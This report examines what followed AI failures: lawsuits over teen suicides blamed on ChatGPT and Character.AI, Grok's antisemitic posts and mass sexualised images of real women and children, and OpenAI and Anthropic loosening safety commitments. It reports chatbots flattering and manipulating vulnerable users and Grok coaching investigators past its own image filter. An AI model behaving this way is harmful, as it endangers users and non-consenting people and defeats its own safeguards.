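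OpenAI also faces suits over mass shootings in Florida and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In the Canadian cases, it argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a violent patient (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). These suits suggest that a developer can also be punished for harming people who aren't its customers, since a bystander's family can sue even if the bystander had no subscription to cancel.

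The type of injury may matter more. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because the state's product liability law requires physical injury, according to Mondaq's article. If other courts follow that decision, people who suffered delusions but no bodily harm could have much weaker claims than bereaved parents.

The pace of lawsuits against OpenAI increased in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. One private suit came from the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026. They say that 23 days before his death, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that it never alerted them (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old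 Mathias Habib*, 2026). The same law group filed two other private suits, which allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026).

Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November for at least $2.035 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), which criticises the suit as a step towards "regulatory capture", says the state based the figure on how many Oregon children use ChatGPT or have access to it. The sum therefore reflects exposure more than proven injury, and a court may never award anything close to it. Counting Florida's earlier suit, at least ten states had sued OpenAI.

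### Congress, the FTC and California

The cases drew attention far beyond the specialists who had noticed Google's missing model card. Newspapers and broadcasters in Jamaica, India and Lebanon covered the cases, and each new complaint, company reply and settlement gave them more to report.

On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, announced orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. They had to explain how they make money from users' engagement, how they test for harm to children before and after release, and what they tell parents. They had 45 days to reply, according to PPC Land. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders under a power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. The orders themselves imposed no fines and required no product changes.

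Five days later Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Garcia told senators that the law must hold companies responsible if they "knowingly design harmful AI technologies that kill kids", as quoted in aggregoctt's *Google and Character.AI negotiate first major settlements in teen chatbot death cases*. Any viewer can understand that sentence from a parent, while a witness testifying about late system cards would need several minutes to explain what a system card is.

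California went further with Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, but exempts ordinary customer-service bots. Operators must maintain and publish a procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2025, after Garcia's suit but before the Raines', so the Raine case may have helped it pass but did not prompt it.

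The statute also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Families had been trying to apply older law on defective products to chatbots. To sue over a breach of the statute's duties, they do not need to prove that a chatbot is a product.

### When the products changed

OpenAI and Character.AI announced their main protections for minors soon after public pressure, though the pressure did not always come from a court.

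| Product change | Date | Pressure before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes a 120-day plan for teenagers and people in crisis | 2 September 2025 | One week after the Raine suit |
| OpenAI announces age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 | 16 September 2025 | The day of the Senate hearing |
| OpenAI launches parental controls | 29 September 2025 | Five weeks after the Raine suit |
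| Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November | 29 October 2025 | A year after the Garcia suit, six weeks after the hearing |
| OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT | 20 January 2026 | Four months after the hearing |
| OpenAI lets ChatGPT contact another person for a user who reports suicidal intent | May 2026 | Six months after the seven California suits |

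The dates show when the companies announced changes, not always when work on them began. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise on the September plan, and a company is unlikely to recruit that many in a week. The lawsuit probably did more to speed up the announcement than to start the project. Character.AI's decision looks more like a response to accumulating pressure, because the company kept offering minors open-ended chat for a year after Garcia sued.

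Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s but relaxed its restrictions on mental health topics a month later. The contact feature works only for adults who have agreed to it beforehand, according to the Ukrainian site Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*, so it would not have helped a 15-year-old like Habib. Oregon alleges that until August 2026 children over 13 could still open an account without confirming a parent's permission.

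### What OpenAI's crisis figures can show

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, the first two shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

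These numbers are rough, and OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement change them a great deal because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are in crisis, and a detector catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It will flag 999 people who are not in crisis, so more than half of its alarms will be false. OpenAI acknowledged the problem but did not publish its own error rate.

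Even a perfect count would provide little evidence about cause. People who already feel suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour, and some of them may be better off for it. The figures do not track the same people over time or compare them with similar people who never used ChatGPT. OpenAI already tests updates on a small group of users, so it could study cause by randomly assigning people to different versions. If signs of crisis became more common among those with the more agreeable version, that would be good evidence that the model caused the increase.

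A population rate cannot settle, either way, the narrower question a jury has to answer about one person. The figures may still matter in court because, from October 2025 on, OpenAI can hardly claim that it did not foresee large numbers of suicidal users. The Raines cannot use that argument, since the death in their case occurred six months earlier.

OpenAI also reported that its new GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, against 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the tests and defined good behaviour, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings. A year later, however, Common Sense Media, an outside group that rates media for families, tried more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response on ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18. According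 to Oregon's complaint, the chatbot offered no source of help in 25% of cases.

OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, so the pressure changed its safety priorities as well as its product.

### Reputation or law

ChatGPT kept growing after the Raines sued in August 2025. It had 500 million weekly users in March 2025, 700 million that August, and 1.2 billion in September 2026, so it gained about 40 million a month before the suit and about 38 million a month after it. OpenAI's revenue grew too. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the deaths, and the totals don't show whether worried parents took their children off it while other people joined. But any reputational penalty among users was too small to see in the totals.

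The measurable consequences for the companies came through legal action. Character.AI and Google settled, and OpenAI must defend itself against dozens of claimants and at least ten states. Character.AI also limited its own freedom to act by ending open-ended conversations with minors, though no court had ordered it to. Fear of liability or of further damage to its reputation could explain that decision, and public evidence doesn't distinguish between the two.

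Comparing the GPT-4o rollback with the Raine suit suggests that a failure with a named victim troubles a company for longer. Hundreds of millions of people could have encountered the sycophantic update, but OpenAI had dealt with it in under a week. The Raine suit, over one boy's death, was still open fifteen months later. Seriousness accounts for some of the difference, since a death is far worse than flattery. The lawsuit accounts for much of the duration, because OpenAI had to meet legal deadlines, such as filing a defence in November 2025, regardless of public interest.

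Lawyers also had a legal strategy they could reuse. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents many of the families, was founded in 2021 to sue social media companies. It had learned to challenge a product's design, because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that a settlement with Meta in August 2026 may have made the attorneys general more eager to pursue another technology company, and many of the October claims resemble those against Meta.

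States can sue without a bereaved plaintiff, though Oregon's complaint relies on Raine and other named victims. Two of its five claims are under the state's law against unlawful trade practices, and it accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safe ChatGPT is. That comes close to treating a false assurance of safety as an offence in itself, but Oregon could make the accusation because parents had relied on the assurance and children had died. A developer that misleads the public about its tests for biological weapons might break the same kind of law, but a state would have much more trouble finding anyone hurt by the false statement.

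## Grok's hateful posts, undressed images and missing safety documents

Oregon filed another chatbot lawsuit on 23 November 2026, six days after it sued OpenAI. This one concerns Grok, which had turned ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and also runs it as an account on X, Musk's social network, where it answers users in public. (xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

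xAI had already had two failures of different kinds in a single week of 2025, so its reactions are easier to compare than Google's, which came thirteen months apart.

### One week in July 2025

In the second week of July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". In the same week, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

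The posts made headlines immediately, and xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior". The company then found related faults in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model, which had none, searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Little more than a week after the posts, xAI had changed the model's prompts (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation) and published the details.

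Specialists noticed that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run. His question was fair, though Anthropic competes with xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. xAI eventually published a model card dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

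xAI's safety framework was even later. The company released a draft in February 2025 and set a 10 May deadline for the final version. Çelebi's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025) reports that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that xAI had missed the deadline. The group had already listed xAI among the companies that fell short of their Seoul commitments, in a report announced in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

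| Failure | Who raised it | Time until xAI acted |
|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic posts | X users and the general press | About a week at most |
| No system card for Grok 4 | Safety researchers and technology reporters | Six weeks |
| Missed deadline for the framework | A watchdog group, then technology sites | 102 days |

The comparison is slightly unfair because changing a prompt takes less work than writing a safety report. But xAI's adviser said the tests were already done, so most of the remaining work should have been writing.

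The missed deadline is also a good test of the idea that broken promises go unpunished because nobody can be sure a company broke them. xAI had chosen the date itself, and anyone could check on 11 May whether the document existed. The missing system card was a less clear breach. xAI never joined the White House commitments, which included a report for each major release, but in Seoul it had committed to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses and to be transparent about risk assessments and their outcomes. If doubt were the main obstacle to punishment, the missed deadline should have caused xAI real trouble, but there is little sign that it did.

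On 14 July, days after the Hitler posts, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Neither the posts nor the missing safety document was enough to make the department drop xAI. But it had presumably chosen its suppliers earlier, so the award does not prove that officials weighed the posts and forgave them.

### What the framework covered

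xAI's (2025) framework, dated 20 August, sets two thresholds for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test, which compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. On misuse, xAI focused on weapons and cyberattacks that could kill more than a hundred people or do over $1 billion of damage.

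Neither threshold concerns pictures of real people. xAI did say it trained its public models to refuse requests showing clear intent to commit a crime that risks severe harm to others, and a request for a sexualised picture of a child arguably qualifies. It also said that having Grok on X helped safety, because staff could watch the public use the chatbot and respond rapidly to risks.

xAI seems to have responded better to a legal deadline than to a voluntary one. California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI (2025) published a revised framework dated 30 December, stating that it complied. Grok's best-known failure began a day or two later. xAI (2026) has since issued another version of the framework, effective from 30 June.

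### How many pictures Grok made

Çelebi's May 2025 article on the missed deadline had already mentioned a report that Grok would remove women's clothes in photographs if a user asked. That December, xAI gave all users image generation and editing, according to Virginia's lawsuit, as described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge in undressed images from 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users began asking the chatbot to undress other people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly on X.

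The larger of two well-known estimates comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and judged 65% of them to be sexualised:

4.6 million × 0.65 ≈ 3 million

It put the number depicting children at about 23,000, or one every 41 seconds. That is 0.5% of all the images, so the estimate is based on roughly 100 pictures in the sample. Chance alone could easily shift that count by 20 either way, which gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000 for the total. The figure is therefore an estimate, although *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) presents it as a minimum. A sexualised picture of a child may also not meet the legal definition of abuse material in some countries.

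The New York Times judged that at least 41% of about 4.4 million images from a nine-day period, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The two estimates differ mainly because the Times counted only women and covered two fewer days. Both leave out images people made privately in the separate Grok app, so neither covers everything the tool produced.

Even if the true numbers were half as large, this would be a far more serious failure than Google's false pictures of historical figures, because the people in the photographs were real, many were private citizens, and they had not consented.

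### Paying users first, then everyone

X first restricted image editing on 8 January, about eight days into the flood of images, by limiting it on the network to paying subscribers. Virginia argues that this change "simply made that generation profitable", according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). The state alleges that X's revenue from purchases in its mobile app then rose 18% in a single day, while the separate Grok app and website stayed free and could make even more graphic pictures.

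xAI's paywall was already restricting free users when Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it on 11 January, so AsiaOne is wrong to present the paywall as a response to those bans. The two governments evidently did not regard a paywall as a safeguard. In mid-January X announced that it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit real people into revealing clothes.

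Virginia calls X's January statements about these changes false or misleading, because people could still use the app and website. Shortly before the suit, state investigators used a test account to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised ones. When the filter blocked a request, Grok identified the words that had triggered it and supplied wording that worked. If that is right, xAI had not fixed the problem ten months after announcing the fix.

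Google had stopped generating pictures of people for six months over errors that injured nobody, but xAI kept selling access to a tool that was making sexualised pictures of children. The seriousness of the harm cannot explain why Google was more cautious. Google had a search business to protect, and its advertisers and customers expected a dependable product, while xAI had advertised Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" other systems rejected.

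Musk replied that critics, including the British government, were looking for an excuse for censorship. He also wrote that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok, "literally zero". That denial covers only naked images, while the estimates count sexualised ones, which can include a child in a bikini. The censorship argument has some force against blocking the whole of X, which Ofcom, the British media regulator, said could affect freedom of expression. But it is a weak defence of the pictures, since xAI itself later said that explicit images of real people made without their consent have "no place" on X or in Grok.

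### Regulators and the missing risk assessment

Officials reacted to the Grok images within days, whereas British parliamentarians took five months to send a letter about Google's missing system card. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) lists a French criminal investigation on 2 January, an Indian government notice on 3 January and a demand from Ofcom for an explanation on 5 January. A European Commission spokesperson called the images "appalling" and "disgusting". In the United States, politicians from both parties condemned them, including Republican Senator Ted Cruz, who called them "unacceptable".

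American states followed within weeks. California opened an investigation and then ordered xAI to stop (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A week later, 35 attorneys general demanded that the company remove the images (North Carolina Department of Justice, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, but it could not do the same for the pictures people made in the separate Grok app. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. A picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web is generally outside the Act. If the picture is pornographic, the company must check users' ages, and Ofcom was still considering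 whether to investigate xAI under that rule. The Act does cover the same picture once somebody shares it on X, so in Britain a picture's visibility helped determine whether the online safety regulator could act on it, as well as whether it made the news.

Ofcom has since narrowed its case to illegal content. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October, explains that X fixed a separate fault in its age checks for pornography, after which Ofcom set aside the duties specific to children without making findings on them. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it has not yet issued a provisional decision. Britain's data protection regulator is separately investigating X and xAI.

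The European Commission opened its investigation into X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that one question is whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

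Part of the European case, like the complaint over Grok 4, is about a missing safety document. But in Europe a statute required X to assess its risks, and millions of offensive pictures gave the regulator an urgent reason to ask for the assessment. Before January, very few people would have cared about a gap in a platform's annual risk report.

The Commission had still not decided the Grok case on 3 December 2026. It did fine X €120 million in December 2025, but for a misleading verification badge, poor information about advertisers and restricted access for researchers. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies for those violations in July. Two of the three violations were failures to disclose information, which suggests that regulators will punish a less visible failure when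 a law clearly forbids it. The case that led to the fine took two years, and at the same pace the Grok decision would come in January 2028.

### The state lawsuits and the European ban

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and xAI under their consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that the companies promised "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity and misled users about their safeguards. As in Oregon's case against OpenAI, the alleged offence includes a false assurance of safety, but in both cases the state can also cite victims. Before suing, Virginia invited the companies to sign a promise of voluntary compliance, and they refused.

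Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, plus restitution and the companies' profits from the conduct. The total depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. A thousand would cost the companies at most $2.5 million, while one for each of the 6.4 million X accounts in the state would bring the maximum to $16 billion. A court is unlikely to accept the second count. No hearing had been scheduled by the time of filing.

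xAI blames the people who typed the requests. It has brought at least three federal lawsuits against users it accuses of abusing the tool, and an Irish minister agreed in January that responsibility lay with users and not X. Users who asked for such pictures do share the blame. But xAI decided what the tool would refuse, and Virginia says its published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage.

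The European Union also changed its law to ban "nudification" apps. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage over Grok. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that a developer may not sell a system intended to make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, or one that lacks reasonable measures to prevent them. The law also forbids using such systems. The requirement for reasonable measures matters most for Grok, because it is a general tool.

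The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Legislators could easily picture the victims. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the Parliament, as saying the apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, was among the people Grok had depicted in bikinis. The same package of amendments postponed other AI Act duties, which protect people who are harder to picture.

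Enforcement looks weak so far. On the ban's first day, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators for the Act, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Vergnolle doubts Europe needed a new ban when it had not finished enforcing the existing rules against X.

### Why the scandal cost so little

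xAI announced on 6 January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion, in the middle of the flood and two days before it restricted anything. SpaceX bought the company in early February. Both facts are weaker evidence of forgiveness than they look. The investors had probably agreed terms before the pictures appeared, and Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in the SpaceX deal. Still, no investor is known to have walked away.

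The available usage figures do not show whether Grok lost users after the scandal began. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for the last quarter of 2025, mostly before the scandal. Virginia counted 986,624 downloads of the Grok app in the state between January 2025 and September 2026, but a total for the whole period cannot show whether people left partway through. Grok may have lost users without anyone outside the company being able to measure it.

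The most likely reason these failures did xAI so little damage is that the people Grok harmed were not its paying customers. Women whose photographs users undressed had no subscription to cancel, and those users got the images they wanted. Most of the parents and politicians who condemned xAI were not customers either. Gemini's failure, by contrast, made Google's product worse for its users, and investors feared they would leave. Musk's control also mattered, because a chief executive who answers to ordinary shareholders might have had to apologise and withdraw the tool.

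The scandal may even have brought in some customers, if Virginia is right that revenue rose 18%. Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to increase X's value, but nobody has proved this. News coverage also declined after X announced its restrictions, as it usually does when there are no new developments.

The legal consequences may yet be large, but they are separate from any reputational penalty. Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, temporarily cutting off access. The investigations and lawsuits could still produce fines, damages and court orders long after most users have forgotten the pictures. The European ban limits what xAI may sell, but it applies equally to rivals, most of whom, according to Virginia, had already built their products to refuse such requests.

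## Loosened safety thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their safety promises in 2025 and 2026. That went further than Google's late report or xAI's missed deadline, because neither Google nor xAI withdrew its promise. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave public reasons, which makes it harder for outsiders to decide how angry to be.

### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of dangerous ability: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous action and persuasion. It described persuasion as the risk of "convincing people to change their beliefs", and OpenAI scored its models on this risk before release. The version of 15 April 2025 moved persuasion "outside the Preparedness Framework". OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political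 campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

The company's reason was that the framework should cover only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion was likely to fail that test because gradual shifts in belief, however important, are hard to measure and rarely sudden.

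OpenAI also gave itself more room to respond to competitors. Under the old rule, it could release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. In the new framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" for safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these fairly demanding conditions.

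OpenAI's record on system cards that spring gave people less reason to trust its judgement. It launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February and published the system card 23 days later. On 14 April, the day before the new framework came out, it released GPT-4.1 without a card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wouldn't get one because it was not a frontier model. That defence is reasonable under the White House commitments, given their limited scope.

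The objections came mostly from technology reporters and safety researchers. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, complained that the company was quietly reducing its commitments, because the new framework no longer required tests of some customised versions of its models. In mid-May OpenAI began publishing the results of some safety tests on a new web page. It may have been responding to this criticism, or to the problems with a GPT-4o update that flattered users, which it had withdrawn about two weeks earlier.

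OpenAI began reversing that update within days. It published the framework the same month but, despite criticism, did not put persuasion back or remove the clause about competitors.

### Anthropic's security standard of May 2025

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. ASL-3 includes a security standard for protecting the model's weights from theft. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed which attackers this standard covered.

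The old wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new wording excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", so the standard no longer had to stop a skilled employee acting alone. In its public version log, Anthropic (2026) describes the change as "a minor revision" to a footnote. Eight days after the change, it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

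Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). The biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought people were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, which defeats the filters on almost any request, than through theft. It judged that employees made little difference to the risk because few of them could steal the model's weights.

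This argument is sensible but incomplete, because one employee could steal the weights and post them online, giving large numbers of people an unguarded model. The change mattered if Anthropic would otherwise have tightened security against its own staff or delayed Claude Opus 4, but it added almost no risk if Anthropic would have found that its existing security already met the old wording. Outsiders could not tell which of these Anthropic would have done.

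Critics objected more to the timing than to the wording. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, complained on X that Anthropic had lowered its standard just before it had to meet it. On launch day, a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on AI risk. Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had also dropped a separate commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.

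Few people outside these circles could have followed the argument. A newspaper would have had to explain safety levels, model weights and two kinds of insider before reaching the complaint. Most readers were more likely to hear that Anthropic had added protection against biological weapons. Anthropic kept the narrower standard, which still matters because ASL-3 later became the minimum that the company promised to maintain whatever its competitors did.

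### The pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund quote the old description of the policy, "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turns the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

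Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models. It defined these as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
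| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Companies are most tempted to cut corners on safety when a race is close, but none of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is as advanced as it is. Anthropic deliberately left this situation out because it believes that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace of AI development.

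Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before it ended. Second, it said governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, it said one company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone, citing the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

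Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises of a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. In the reports, Anthropic must disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are as bad. The roadmap's goals are not binding, but outsiders can check whether Anthropic claims to have met them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to build an internal method that found at least as many serious ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal with a target date of 1 January 2027, and recorded it as complete on 6 October 2026 after making the comparison and judging the result itself.

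### Wide coverage and small corrections

The rewrite was far more visible than the 2025 changes. TIME reported it first, and CNN and Bloomberg also covered it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* brought the story to a video game audience. Futurism, a technology site, suggested that Anthropic might be becoming more like its competitors. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, explained the old pledge in plain terms, saying that if Anthropic could not keep its tools safe, "they would stop building them".

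Much of the coverage simplified both versions of the policy. The passage PC Gamer quotes from the original says that the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause, while NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* describes a commitment never to train a system without a guarantee of adequate safety measures. Readers could easily miss that the new policy still contained promises to delay. The simplification probably made the breach easier to understand and increased the anger, but it also allowed Anthropic's defenders to make accurate corrections.

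Specialists were more divided. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, told TIME that Anthropic believed it needed to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. His diagnosis is worrying, but it criticises the state of the field more than Anthropic's motives. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had expected a bad reaction. He wrote in a personal defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise its policy but that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the commitments were binding.

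Anthropic first responded with a change to the text on 2 April, 37 days after the rewrite. Version 3.1 added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where its rules did not require it. Anthropic made the change after readers pointed out unclear language, and said that it did not significantly alter the substance. This was accurate, because a company that promises to consider pausing can still decide to continue.

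In the same version, Anthropic clarified what it means by doubling the rate of AI progress. Suppose in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the result would be 9 × 9 = 81. Some readers had thought Anthropic might mean doubling its researchers' productivity, which would be a much smaller change.

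Later versions strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with regular security clearance. It now has to show them to at least 200 employees, and the rest of those staff receive a version with a few redactions. Anthropic made the change to protect very sensitive information as the company grew, which is a fair reason, but fewer staff can now compare the full reports with what the company does.

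Nothing suggests that legislators or regulators punished Anthropic for the rewrite. They had little to enforce, because the pledge was voluntary and Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. Anthropic's board can approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed chance to object before Anthropic drops a promise.

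### Anthropic's revenue after the rewrite

Anthropic reported a revenue run rate of $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $30 billion in April. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, so these figures correspond to about $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion a month. Customers clearly did not leave in large numbers, but some may still have cared.

The missing figure is how fast Anthropic would have grown if it had kept the pledge. Growth from $14 billion to $30 billion in about two months is roughly 46% a month. Suppose that growth would otherwise have been 50%:

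expected run rate = 14 × 1.5 × 1.5 = $31.5 billion

The rewrite would then have cost Anthropic $1.5 billion a year in revenue, but nobody could detect that loss in the published figures, because nobody can estimate the growth rate of such a young company to within four percentage points.

Demand for AI models was rising quickly, especially among businesses, which are slow to switch. In the same weeks, Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over unrestricted military use of its models. The dispute may have won it some customers and lost it others. NDTV reported the dropped pledge and the Pentagon's deadline in one article, so some readers may have concluded that the government had forced the change. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company made the change because of competition.

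Investors also kept funding Anthropic. It later raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that in November it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. It ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion. Those sums rule out a large and lasting financial penalty but, like the revenue figures, they can't rule out a small one. Some investors may also have preferred a company that had stopped promising to halt its own product.

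### A broken promise or a more workable policy

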